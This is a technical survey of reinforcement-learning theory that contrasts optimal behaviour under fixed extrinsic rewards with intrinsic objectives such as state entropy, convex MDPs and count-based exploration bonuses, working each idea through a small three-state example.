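# Optimal behaviour under intrinsic objectives, and why it is less well understood than under extrinsic reward

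## What is known about optimal behaviour under an extrinsic reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot's controller, learns by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward, and it learns to act in ways that collect more reward over time. In most applications, a designer chooses an extrinsic reward, which is one that fits a task, for instance 1 for a win at backgammon and 0 for a loss. Researchers also train agents without any task, using intrinsic objectives, which the agent calculates from its own experience. These measure how varied its situations are, how badly it predicted the latest one, how much it has learned about its surroundings, or how much influence it has over what comes next. Researchers usually use them to get an agent to explore, or to pick up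 skills, before anybody knows which task those skills will serve.

The theory of optimal behaviour under an extrinsic reward dates from Richard Bellman's work in the 1950s and is nearly complete for small problems. It describes the best way to act, gives a procedure for computing it, and sets out conditions under which a learning agent finds it. For intrinsic objectives, comparable results are partial and differ between objectives. Much of this difference arises because an intrinsic reward may lack a few properties of a fixed reward.

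### States, policies and returns

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Reinforcement Learning*, a Princeton doctoral thesis (Ding, 2026), lists its parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, however the agent reached the current state.

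A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action. A Markov policy depends only on the current state, while a history-dependent policy may also depend on everything that has happened so far. A deterministic Markov policy always takes the same action in a given state.

The return is the sum of the rewards still to come, with each reward multiplied by γ once for every step of delay:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

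With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35. The agent's aim is to make the expected return as large as possible. (Some analyses drop the discount and maximise the long-run average reward per step. Most of the results below carry over, sometimes with an extra condition.)

A world with three states, A, B and C, is enough to illustrate the theory. From A the agent chooses to go to B or C, and from either of these it must return to A. Each step taken in B earns a reward of 1, no other step earns a reward, and γ is 0.9. The agent's only decision is the probability p of choosing B when it is at A. Choosing B every time is obviously best, but the example shows how the theory leads to that answer, and the same world will be used again with an intrinsic objective in place of the reward.

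### Why some deterministic policy is always optimal

Most of the theory is simpler in terms of occupancy than in terms of sequences of actions. Occupancy is the share of time that a policy spends in each state, or in each state-action pair, with later steps counting for less when the problem has a discount. For an agent that starts at A in the three-state world, the shares are 0.526 for A, 0.474p for B and 0.474(1 − p) for C. A's share is more than half because the agent starts there and early steps count the most.

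The return depends on the policy only through these shares, and it is linear in them. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) proves the well-known result that the expected return, scaled by 1 − γ, equals the reward of each state-action pair times its occupancy, summed over all pairs. In the three-state world that sum is 1 × 0.474p, so an agent that goes to B half the time collects half as much as one that always goes there.

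Not every set of shares is achievable. No policy can spend all its time in B, because the only way back to B leads through A. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, express the restriction as a balance of flows:

occupancy of s = (1 − γ) × probability of starting in s + γ × occupancy flowing into s

For A, the equation gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.474 = 0.526, as it should. Since the equations are linear, the achievable occupancies form a polytope, a flat-sided shape that generalises the polygon to any number of dimensions. In the three-state world, the polytope is a line segment with "always B" at one end, "always C" at the other, and the mixed policies in between.

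A linear function on a flat-sided solid always reaches its maximum at a corner, even when it also reaches it along a whole edge. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that the corners of the set of possible occupancies are exactly the occupancies of deterministic policies. According to *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026), the same correspondence holds for long-run averages, provided that under every policy the agent ends up circulating within a single set of states. So for any extrinsic reward in a finite MDP, some deterministic Markov policy is optimal.

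Memory does not increase the best achievable return. Suppose the agent alternates between B and C, starting with B. A Markov policy cannot do this, because its choice at A cannot depend on the last trip. Yet the alternating policy has the same discounted occupancy as a Markov policy that picks B with probability 0.552 on every visit, and hence the same return, 2.62. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (2018) shows that, in general, every policy has the same occupancy and value as some stationary Markov policy. The theorem applies to MDPs in which the process eventually ends, and it covers discounted problems if 1 − γ is treated as the chance of ending at each step.

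As Ding states, these results require that the transition probabilities and the reward depend only on the current state and action, and do not change over time. The argument from corners also requires the objective to be linear, which rules out, for instance, the entropy of the states an agent visits. Zahavy and colleagues show that for some nonlinear objectives, no fixed reward has the same optimum.

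### Computing the optimum, and learning it

Knowing that the answer is a corner does not locate it. A problem with 100 states and 4 actions in each has 4¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, about 10⁶⁰, and nobody searches through them one at a time. The practical route is the Bellman equation, a recursion that gives the value of a state from the immediate reward and the values of the states that follow. For optimal behaviour it reads:

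Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × average over next states s′ of [max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

Here Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. In the three-state world, the equation becomes three equations. The value of A is 0.9 times the larger of the values of B and C, the value of B is 1 plus 0.9 times the value of A, and the value of C is 0.9 times the value of A. The solution is 4.74 for A, 5.26 for B and 4.26 for C. From A, going to B is worth 4.74 and going to C is worth 3.84, so the optimal policy always chooses B.

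The equation defines the values in terms of themselves, but it has exactly one solution. Its right-hand side can be treated as an operation, the Bellman optimality operator, that takes a guess at the values and returns a new guess. If two guesses differ by at most 1 in every state, the new guesses differ by at most γ. The reward is the same for both, so it cancels. Taking the best action and averaging over next states cannot widen the gap, and the discount then shrinks it to at most γ. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the operator a γ-contraction in the supremum norm. Applying a contraction repeatedly moves every starting guess towards the same fixed point, which here is the set of optimal values. In the three-state world, a starting guess of zero everywhere has a largest error of 5.26. Each round removes a tenth of the remaining error, and after 60 rounds it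 is below 0.01.

The proof depends on the two rewards cancelling. If the reward changed with the guess, or with the policy that the guess implies, they would not cancel, and the proof would fail as it stands.

Computing values this way requires the transition probabilities, which a learning agent usually lacks. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, learns from experience instead. After each step, the agent moves its estimate for the action it just took part of the way towards a target, which is the reward it received plus γ times the best estimate at the next state. Suppose all estimates start at zero and each update moves an estimate halfway to its target. The first step in B raises the estimate there to 0.5. The next time the agent goes from A to B, the estimate for that move rises to 0.225, half of 0.9 × 0.5. Updates like these pass the value of B back to the decision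 that leads to it.

The estimates converge to the optimal values with probability 1 under conditions that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* lists. There must be finitely many states and actions, and the rewards must be bounded. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often, or it could miss a better action. For example, if C gave a reward of 0.5, an agent that went to C on its first few visits to A and then always took the action with the highest estimate would never find out about B. The step sizes must add up to infinity, so that they can correct any starting error, but their squares must have a finite sum, so that the noise dies out. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meets both requirements. Under these conditions, the policy of taking the highest-valued action also becomes optimal in the limit, as *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*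 (2026) notes.

Published convergence proofs in reinforcement learning have sometimes contained errors or gaps. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, cites an erratum that withdrew a major result of an accepted paper, another accepted paper whose central proof was invalid, and a gap in a standard textbook. Zhang therefore used Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, to prove that Q-learning converges for finite MDPs when the agent gathers its data with a fixed policy. This leaves very little room to doubt the result for small problems. The proof also avoids a step size common in older proofs, which depends on how often the agent has visited each state-action pair and is rarely used in practice.

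Zahavy and colleagues cite a bound, for a different algorithm, in which the number of samples needed for a nearly optimal policy grows with 1/(1 − γ)³. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies that bound by a thousand. Ordinary Q-learning scales worse with the length of the horizon than methods that plan with a model, according to *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*.

### Changes to the reward that leave the optimum alone

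Designers often want to change a reward to speed up learning without changing what the agent ends up doing. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, because it multiplies every return by that number. If the reward in B is 10 instead of 1, the value of A becomes 47.4 and "always B" is still the best policy. Many agents maximise a weighted sum of an intrinsic and an extrinsic reward, which *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) describes as the main way to combine them. Doubling only one term of that sum may well change which policy is best.

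Potential-based shaping is a less obvious case. The designer gives each state a number Φ, its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a move from s to s′. Along any path, the potential of each state is added when the agent arrives and subtracted, equally discounted, when it leaves, so the two terms cancel. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, and it is the same for every policy, so the optimal policies don't change. Suppose γ is 0.9, C has a potential of 10, and A and B have 0. The agent now gains an extra 9 by going to C and loses 10 when it leaves. That loss comes one step later, so it is discounted to 9 and cancels the gain, and the policy "always B" remains optimal.

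A plain bonus, by contrast, can change the optimal policy. If the agent receives 1 each time it arrives at C and nothing is subtracted when it leaves, always choosing C is worth 5.26 from A and always choosing B is worth 4.74, so the optimal policy changes from always B to always C. A bonus for novelty or surprise, added to a task reward, usually has no such subtraction either, so there is no general guarantee that the agent will still do the task in the best way.

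### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

Researchers express most intrinsic objectives in terms of three quantities from information theory. One is entropy, the average unpredictability of a random outcome, which is −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible value. The unit is the bit if the logarithm has base 2 and the nat if it has base e. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and ten equally likely outcomes have about 3.32 bits (the last example is from Belikov, 2026, *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*).

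Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the entropy of another. Suppose the agent at A tosses a fair coin to choose between B and C. The next state has 1 bit of entropy before the result of the toss is known and none afterwards, so the mutual information between action and next state is 1 bit. If wind carried the agent to B or C regardless of its choice, the mutual information would be 0.

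The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution, p, is from another, q. It is defined as Σ p log(p/q). The divergence from a fair coin to one that lands heads nine times in ten is 0.74 bits, but in the opposite direction it is 0.53 bits. Because the order matters, KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Mutual information is the KL divergence from the joint distribution of two variables to the joint distribution they would have if they were independent.

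### What makes a reward intrinsic

The distinction between extrinsic and intrinsic comes from psychology and has never had a single agreed meaning in machine learning. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Chentanez, Barto and Singh, 2004) adopts the psychologists' definition, in which behaviour is intrinsically motivated when an organism engages in it for its own sake rather than to solve a specific practical problem. This defines intrinsic motivation by its purpose, which is awkward to apply to an artificial agent because a learning algorithm treats all reward signals the same way, whatever their source. The paper's model also places the source of all reward signals, called the critic, inside the organism, where both food and surprise produce their signals.

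Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, concludes that rewards lie on a continuum from clearly extrinsic to clearly intrinsic, with no clean line between the two. He explains that they can't be sorted by whether their trigger lies inside or outside the body, because curiosity usually starts with an object in the outside world, while the reward from food depends on the state of the body.

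More recent authors have tried to define the distinction more precisely. Belikov calls a reward intrinsic if the agent can compute it from what it observes during its lifetime, without access to hidden properties of the environment. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (2026), a review that spans neuroscience and reinforcement learning, proposes a mathematical test in which an extrinsic reward is a function of state and action only, while an intrinsic reward also depends on the agent's policy. Aubret and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan, treat a reward as extrinsic if it is a static function of the environment that does not depend on the agent's previous experience. They class hunger as extrinsic even though it is internal.

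These definitions agree on the easy cases but disagree on others. The table applies each one literally to four signals. Empowerment, in the third row, is the maximum mutual information between an agent's actions and its future states, over all possible probability distributions of those actions.

| Signal | Sought for its own sake | Computable from observations | Depends on the policy | Depends on past experience |
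|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game score shown on the screen | extrinsic | intrinsic | extrinsic | extrinsic |
| Error of the agent's own learned predictions | intrinsic | intrinsic | fits neither class | intrinsic |
| Exact empowerment of a state | intrinsic | extrinsic, since it needs the true transition probabilities | extrinsic | extrinsic |
| How unlikely the agent's action was under its own policy | intrinsic | intrinsic | intrinsic | intrinsic |

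Belikov's wording is probably too loose there, since he would hardly want to count a game score as intrinsic. The test by policy doesn't cover prediction error, which depends on what the agent has learned and so is neither a fixed function of state and action nor an explicit function of the policy. Recent sources disagree about empowerment. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* gives it as an example of a policy-dependent reward, but Belikov notes that it depends on the state, the dynamics and the available actions, and not on the policy, because its definition already maximises over action probabilities. Belikov is right about the exact quantity. The review's description fits the version that agents often optimise in practice, the mutual information under their current policy, which changes with the policy.

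For questions of optimality, whether a reward is called intrinsic or extrinsic matters less than whether it is a fixed function of state and action. The polytope, the contraction and the convergence theorem all apply to any such reward, whatever the motive behind it. Some of them may still hold in altered form for other rewards. For example, the entropy of an agent's future paths depends on the policy, but it is a sum of per-step terms and satisfies a Bellman equation. A broad working definition is therefore the most useful. An intrinsic objective is a task-independent quantity that an agent maximises, computed from its own experience, policy, knowledge or options, and an intrinsic reward is its per-step form.

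### Optimum, learning and behaviour

Understanding an objective can mean at least three things: knowing what its optimum is, whether a learning agent reaches that optimum, or what behaviour the optimum produces in a given world. In the three-state world with a reward in B, all three are known. The optimum is to always choose B, Q-learning finds it if the agent keeps trying both actions, and the agent then moves back and forth between A and B endlessly.

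Even under an extrinsic reward, we may not be able to predict where the agent will go from the optimal value alone. If C, like B, has a reward of 1, the optimal value of A is still 4.74 and learning still finds it, but every policy now attains it. The theorem guarantees only that some deterministic policy is among the best, and when policies tie like this, random ones may be equally good. This limits the claim in *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* that maximising an extrinsic reward makes behaviour collapse into a deterministic policy with a small repertoire of patterns. A deterministic policy in a rich world can also produce very intricate behaviour, and Ding makes the related point that a simple reward may lead to a highly complicated strategy.

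The behaviour an agent learns can likewise differ from the optimal behaviour. An agent that stops exploring too soon can settle on C even when B gives twice the reward, although the optimal choice is easy to work out from the transition table.

### Where the guarantees for extrinsic reward run out

The theory of optimal behaviour under an extrinsic reward is hard to apply to large problems. The convergence theorem for Q-learning assumes that the agent keeps a table with an entry for every state-action pair and tries every pair infinitely often. A world described by a hundred yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ states, too many for any agent to visit even once each. Barto observes that optimisation hardly ever finds a global optimum in large problems, and that nobody would know if it did.

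Engineers therefore replace the table with a function that generalises from states the agent has seen to states it has not, but this weakens the guarantees. The simplest such function is a weighted sum of chosen features. Even in this linear case, researchers believed for decades that Q-learning's estimates might grow without bound. *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives new convergence results for it. Zahavy and colleagues suggest only that similar guarantees "might hold" for neural networks with enough capacity.

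Milosevic and Scherf use this weakness to argue against drawing too sharp a contrast. The relation between a neural network's parameters and the occupancy of its policy is so irregular that training is a search for a local optimum anyway. Common methods take small steps, and at each step they treat the objective as if it were linear near the current policy. The same methods can be used on a non-linear objective with a well-defined slope, so they argue that at this scale it is not fundamentally harder to optimise than an ordinary reward. The argument is persuasive for methods that adjust a policy directly. As they acknowledge, it does not extend to Q-learning, because the Bellman optimality equation does not describe the optimum of a non-linear objective. Their demonstrations are also tiny, using a five-by-five grid and an MDP with two states. The argument shows only that training often fails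 to reach the optimum of either kind of objective in large problems, and it leaves open what the optimum of an intrinsic objective is.

The designer also has to choose the reward. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* uses the example of a dishwashing robot. An engineer might reward it for the number of clean, unbroken dishes per hour, then add extra credit for delicate glasses, then terms for energy and noise, and each term needs a more or less arbitrary weight. If the robot is moved to a student canteen without delicate glasses, the weights no longer fit. It is easy to construct rewards with worse optima. If the robot earns a point for each dish it cleans and loses nothing for dirtying one, its best policy may be to soil and wash the same plate for as long as it runs. The bonus for arriving at C was a smaller example of the same problem. The designer might have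 meant it to encourage exploration, but the optimal policy was never to visit B again. With a fixed reward and a world this small, a designer can at least compute the optimum beforehand, see the fault, and correct the reward.

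## Maximising the variety of states visited

The bonus for arriving at C was a poor encouragement to explore because it stayed the same however often the agent had already been there. A designer who wants exploration can instead reward the agent for spreading its time evenly. The usual measure is the entropy of the occupancy, or state entropy:

H(d) = −Σ d(s) log d(s)

Here d(s) is the occupancy of state s. State entropy is zero for an agent that never leaves one state, and largest for an agent that divides its time equally among all states. Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, give two reasons for maximising it before the agent has a task. The resulting policy is a useful starting point for learning many tasks in the same environment, and visiting states evenly makes the agent more likely to find a reward that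 only a few states offer.

State entropy concerns where the agent goes, not how random its actions or paths are. An agent that picks every action at random may still spend most of its time near where it started. A later section covers the randomness of actions and paths.

### Why the best policy can be a random one

In the long run, the agent in the three-state world spends half its time in A whatever it does, and splits the other half between B and C. If it always chooses B, its occupancy is (1/2, 1/2, 0), which has an entropy of 1 bit. If it tosses a fair coin at A, its occupancy is (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), which has an entropy of 1.5 bits. The coin toss is optimal because every other probability of choosing B gives a lower entropy. An equal split among the three states would have an entropy of 1.58 bits, but no policy achieves it because the agent has to return to A on every second step.

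Under an extrinsic reward some deterministic policy would have been optimal. That fails here because entropy is concave in the occupancy, not linear. A function is concave if its value at the average of two points is at least the average of its values at those points. "Always B" and "always C" have 1 bit each, but the average of their occupancies has 1.5. On the line segment of achievable occupancies, the entropy therefore reaches its maximum in the middle, not at an end. In larger worlds the best occupancy may likewise lie inside the polytope, away from the corners, and a Markov policy can then reach it only by randomising somewhere. (It need not always do so. If the states form a ring, an agent that always steps clockwise visits them all equally often.)

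The natural candidate for an ordinary reward with the same optimum is −log d(s), since its average over the agent's time is the entropy. At the optimum, this reward is 1 in A and 2 in both B and C. If the designer fixes it at those values, every policy earns 1.5 per step on average, so the reward doesn't single out the coin toss. "Always B", for example, earns 1 in A half the time and 2 in B the other half.

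No other fixed reward does either. If B's reward is higher than C's, only "always B" is optimal; if C's is higher, only "always C" is; and if they are equal, all policies tie. This is a small example of Zahavy and colleagues' result that some nonlinear objectives have no equivalent fixed reward.

Recalculating the reward whenever the policy changes doesn't help by itself. If the policy is "always B", the agent never visits C, so the reward for C, −log d(C), is infinite and the best response is "always C". B then has the infinite reward, so the agent switches back, and it can keep alternating forever without ever choosing between B and C at random.

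### Reaching the optimum with ordinary reinforcement learning

*Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018) turns this switching into a working algorithm by keeping the old policies. The algorithm maintains a mixture, a list of policies with a weight for each. To run the mixture, the agent draws one policy at the start according to the weights and follows it throughout.

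In each round, the algorithm estimates d(s), the occupancy of each state s under the current mixture of policies. It then sets the reward in each state to the derivative of the objective with respect to d(s), which for entropy is −log d(s) minus a constant. This reward stays fixed for the rest of the round, so any standard reinforcement-learning method can look for a policy that is nearly optimal for it. The algorithm adds that policy to the mixture with a small weight η and multiplies the old weights by 1 − η. This is a conditional-gradient (Frank–Wolfe) method, which repeatedly makes a linear approximation to the objective at the current point and takes a small step towards the corner of the feasible set that maximises the approximation.

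Suppose η is 0.1 and the mixture starts as "always B" alone. In the first round the best policy is "always C", which enters the mixture with a weight of 0.1. C is still the rarer state, so the algorithm keeps adding "always C", and the weight of B falls from 0.9 to 0.81, then 0.73, reaching 0.48 after seven rounds. B is now the rarer state, so the algorithm adds "always B". From then on the weight of B stays between 0.45 and 0.55, where the entropy is at least 1.496 bits. A smaller η would bring the entropy closer to 1.5 bits but take more rounds.

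This is reliable because entropy is concave. The linear approximation lies on or above the entropy everywhere, so the predicted gain is at least as large as the true gap to the optimum. Moving a fraction η of the way therefore closes at least a fraction η of the gap, apart from small losses due to curvature and to errors in estimation and planning.

Adjusting action probabilities directly has no such guarantee, because entropy is not concave in the policy. Hazan and colleagues prove this with a six-state world. In a world of that size, one state can lead to two others, which lead to the last three. Two different policies can then each reach the last three states with equal probability, while the policy halfway between them reaches those states with unequal probabilities, such as 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8.

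How long the algorithm takes depends on how smooth the objective is. If its slope and curvature have fixed limits, the number of rounds needed to get within ε of the optimum grows roughly as 1/ε, whatever the number of states. Entropy doesn't qualify, since its slope is infinite at zero occupancy. Hazan and colleagues therefore add a small constant inside the logarithm, after which their bound on the number of rounds grows with the number of states and with 1/ε². For an agent that also has to learn the transition probabilities, they prove that the following number of episodes is enough, up to logarithmic factors, with S states and A actions:

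S²A / (ε³(1 − γ)²) + S³/ε⁶

Halving the tolerated error multiplies the last term by 64. A polynomial bound like this shows that the problem is tractable in principle, but it would be little help to an engineer with a large state space.

In what they call a proof of concept, they trained agents on two small control problems, a car on a hill and a pendulum, and on a simulated walking robot called Ant, and compared them with agents that acted at random. As the mixture grew, Ant reached more distinct positions in the same amount of time. Neural networks did the planning, with no guarantee of how close they came to the best policy in each round. The experiments also replaced entropy with a related training objective, the KL divergence from the uniform distribution to the occupancy.

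The mixture's behaviour is varied only on average over runs, which may not be what a designer intended. In the three-state world, about half of all runs go to B every time and the other half go to C every time. A designer can convert the mixture into a single Markov policy with the same occupancy by choosing each action in a state as often as the mixture does there on average. Here, the resulting policy is close to the coin toss. But an agent that kept only the policy from the latest round would either always go to B or always go to C, and would achieve 1 bit of entropy.

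### A game between a policy and a reward

Zahavy and colleagues describe the problem as a game between one player who chooses the policy and another who chooses the reward, which helps to explain why a fixed reward isn't enough. (They work with costs, which are negative rewards.) For state entropy, the reward player chooses a probability distribution q over the states, and the agent receives a reward of −log q(s) whenever it is in state s. The policy player tries to maximise the average reward, and the reward player tries to minimise it. Against a policy with occupancy d, the reward player's best choice is q = d, which makes the average reward exactly the entropy of d. The highest average reward that the policy player can guarantee is therefore the largest achievable entropy, which is 1.5 bits in the three-state world.

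At the equilibrium, the reward player announces (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), which gives the frozen reward again, so every policy does equally well against it. But only the coin toss guarantees 1.5 bits, because the reward player can lower the average reward of any other policy by changing its announcement. If the agent switched to "always B", for example, the reward player could announce (1/2, 1/2, 0), and the average reward would fall to 1 bit.

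The general construction uses Fenchel duality, which expresses a concave function as the minimum of the linear functions that lie on or above it. Each of those linear functions is an ordinary reward plus a constant. A player's regret is its shortfall compared with the best single choice in hindsight. Zahavy and colleagues show that if both players learn by rules whose average regret goes to zero, the average of the occupancies converges to the optimum. The individual policies may keep switching forever.

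The method of Hazan and colleagues is a special case of this game, in which the reward player picks the best reward against the average of all past occupancies and the policy player solves each round completely. Solving each round completely is wasteful because the reward then changes. Zahavy and colleagues prove that the policy player can instead make one update per round with an existing algorithm, UCRL2, and that this reduces the growth in the number of samples from 1/ε³ to 1/ε².

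The proof of this improvement assumes that the reward player has access to the true occupancies, and estimating these afresh for each policy brings the total back to 1/ε³. Zahavy and colleagues conjecture that reusing old data would avoid this increase. They also assume bounded rewards, so their rates apply to a smoothed entropy. Hazan and colleagues' bound for the entropy itself still contains the 1/ε⁶ term.

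Both approaches work for any sufficiently smooth concave function of the occupancy, not only entropy. Maximising such a function is equivalent to minimising a convex cost, so these problems are called convex MDPs. They include imitating an expert by matching the expert's occupancy, and maximising a reward while keeping some cost below a limit. Objectives for learning distinguishable skills can fall outside this class, because they may require maximising a convex function.

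If the function can have any shape, researchers call the problem a general-utility MDP. Work on both classes continues. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) studies fixed-length episodes in which the transition probabilities are unknown but follow a bilinear model, which can replace a table with a separate entry for every state and action. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a family of utility functions indexed by a parameter, instead of the single function used in earlier work.

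### When only one run counts

The results so far concern the entropy of the expected occupancy, which is an average over infinitely many runs. For an agent that has only one run, the entropy of the visits in that run matters more. In the three-state world, an agent that starts at A makes two trips in four steps, counting the start as the first step. If it tosses a coin to choose each trip, half of its runs go to the same place twice, for an entropy of 1 bit, and the other half go to both places, for 1.5 bits, so the average is 1.25 bits. If it alternates, every run has 1.5 bits. Both policies have the same expected occupancy, (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), so they score the same on the objective that Hazan and colleagues optimise.

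A clock could replace memory in this example, because the agent could plan in advance to visit B first and C second. But suppose wind carries the agent to the wrong place on one trip in five. Choosing by coin toss still averages 1.25 bits and the clock-based plan averages 1.34, while an agent that remembers where it landed and then aims for the other place averages 1.4. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning*, prove that both gaps also occur in discounted problems without a fixed end, where for some convex objectives the best policy that uses a clock beats every policy that doesn't, and a policy that uses the history does better still.

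Mutti and colleagues prove that, for a single run of fixed length, there is always an optimal policy that is deterministic and history-dependent. They convert the problem into an ordinary MDP by treating each possible history as a separate state and giving the entropy of the visits as a reward at the end. This reward is a fixed function of the enlarged state, so the theorem for extrinsic rewards applies. They also show that Markov policies are suboptimal whenever the best of them has to randomise. A Markov policy randomises because it cannot take into account where the agent has already been. In their nine-step simulation of a three-state world much like this one, the history-dependent policy followed an optimal route in every run, while the best Markov policy often did not.

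Treating histories as states makes the Bellman equation apply again, but it can greatly increase the number of states. With ten original states and twenty steps, there may be 10²⁰ histories. Mutti and colleagues prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard, so a fast general method for it would also give fast methods for a large class of problems that have no known ones. They prove this by reduction from 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a given logical formula.

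One step in their proof sketch seems to be wrong. It obtains the best Markov policy by averaging the best history-dependent policy's choices over the possible histories. In the windy example, the averaged policy achieves only 1.30 bits, compared with 1.34 for the plan by the clock.

The conclusion still holds, because a shorter argument also proves it. Suppose an agent travels between towns joined by one-way roads and has exactly as many steps as there are towns. A run has the highest conceivable entropy only if it visits every town once. An optimal policy would therefore reveal whether such a route exists, which is the Hamiltonian path problem and is NP-hard. The difficulty goes away when entropy is measured on visits pooled across runs, since different runs can then cover different parts of the map.

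Practical methods have to keep less than the full history. Mutti and colleagues suggest a window of recent states, a fading count of past visits, or a recurrent neural network. A window of two states is enough in their three-state world, but in River Swim, where the agent struggles to reach the far end of a short chain of states, no window shorter than the whole run is enough.

Santos and colleagues show that the problem becomes an ordinary MDP if the agent tracks a running tally of occupancy instead of the history. They solve it with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations and concentrates on those that look best. Given enough simulations, it provably finds the best action. Cutting the run off after H steps introduces an error of at most 8Lγᴴ, where L limits how steeply the objective can change. When γ is 0.9 and H is 100, this is about 0.0002L. However, the search needs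 a model of the environment, which an agent exploring a new environment usually lacks.

### Count-based bonuses and the entropy reward as one family

An older way to encourage exploration, the count-based bonus, also uses visit counts. It adds β/√n(s) to the task reward, where n(s) is the number of visits to state s and β is a weight. A state with 4 visits gets a bonus of 0.5β, and a state with 100 visits gets 0.1β. The square root comes from Hoeffding's bound: after n samples of a bounded random quantity, the error of their average is very probably no more than a constant divided by √n. An agent that adds this margin to its estimate assumes each state is as good as the evidence allows, so it tries the states it is unsure of.

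In the three-state world without a task reward, such an agent goes to whichever of B and C it has visited less. Its visit counts serve as a memory, so it alternates between the two and gets the full 1.5 bits of entropy in four steps, although its reward isn't defined in terms of entropy.

Nedergaard and Morales (2026), in *An Information-Geometric Approach to Artificial Curiosity*, argue that the count-based bonus and the entropy reward belong to a single family, which they derive from general requirements. Their premise is that an intrinsic reward should depend on the agent's information about the environment, not on how the agent represents that information. They consider rewards that are functions of p(s), where p is a probability distribution over states, and impose two requirements on them.

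One demand is that the reward must not change when the agent and the environment move p forward by a step. In the three-state world with a coin toss, the distribution "certainly in A" fails, because one step later the agent is certainly not in A. The long-run occupancy (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) passes, since one step turns it into itself. Nedergaard and Morales prove that the occupancy is the only distribution with this property, so p must be d. (For runs of fixed length they count the reset at the end as one of the steps.)

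The other demand, called information monotonicity, is that merging states must never lower the agent's total intrinsic reward, and may leave it unchanged only if the merging loses no information. Suppose the agent can't distinguish B from C and treats them as one region of size two. An agent that always goes to B has a true entropy of 1 bit, but merging hides its preference for B, so it appears to split half its time evenly between B and C, which gives 1.5 bits. If the agent instead chooses between B and C by coin toss, merging loses no information and the total is 1.5 bits either way.

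Only rewards of the form f(1/d(s)), where f is strictly concave, meet both demands. This is because merging states replaces their separate values of 1/d with an average, and a function is strictly concave exactly when its value at an average exceeds the average of its values. The total reward, Σ d(s) f(1/d(s)), is then a concave function of the occupancy, so all these objectives are convex MDPs and the algorithms above apply to them, after smoothing if necessary.

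To narrow down f, Nedergaard and Morales look at what happens when a designer adds the intrinsic reward, with weight β, to a task reward. Each β has its own best occupancy, and as β grows these optima trace a path from the best occupancy for the task to the uniform one. They require this path to be a geodesic, the equivalent of a straight line, in a geometry of probability distributions that stays the same under any relabelling that preserves information. A theorem by Nikolai Čencov leaves one free number in that geometry apart from its scale. They call it α, and prove that only this family has the required paths:

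reward(s) = 4/(1 − α²) × [(1/d(s))^((1 + α)/2) − 1]

At α = 0 this becomes 4/√d(s) − 4, which has the same form as the count-based bonus. As α approaches −1 it becomes −log d(s), the entropy reward.

The choice of α affects how rarely the agent visits states that are bad for the task. Nedergaard and Morales use a world of two states, with task rewards of 0 and 1, in which the agent can freely stay or switch. With β at 0.2, the agent spends 0.7% of its time in the state with reward 0 under the entropy reward, and about 8% when α = 0.

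### How much the derivation settles

Requiring monotonicity is reasonable, because without it an agent could lower its apparent variety by seeing less, or raise it by splitting states without learning anything. The other requirements are less well justified.

An agent's information about a state depends on how often it has visited that state over its lifetime, whereas d(s) depends only on its current policy. If the agent visited a state a million times under earlier policies but rarely goes there now, the reward for returning is high, although there may be nothing left to learn. For the same reason, this reward matches count-based bonuses only for a fixed total number of steps. Over a lifetime, 1/√n fades and the agent turns to its task, but 1/√d does not fade, so with a constant β the agent keeps exploring.

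The derivation also assumes that the reward depends only on the probability of the current state. Rewards for information gained or for control over the future do not meet this assumption, so the uniqueness result does not apply to them.

The demands also don't settle what counts as one state. If C has a screen that shows one of ten pictures at random on each visit, and the state includes the picture, the policy with the highest entropy goes to C on ten trips out of eleven. Researchers call such a source of meaningless variety a noisy TV, and it is better known as a problem for agents that seek surprise. A designer could make the coin toss optimal again by giving each picture a tenth of the weight of an ordinary state. Nedergaard and Morales's theory allows either choice because it takes the measure of each state's size as given.

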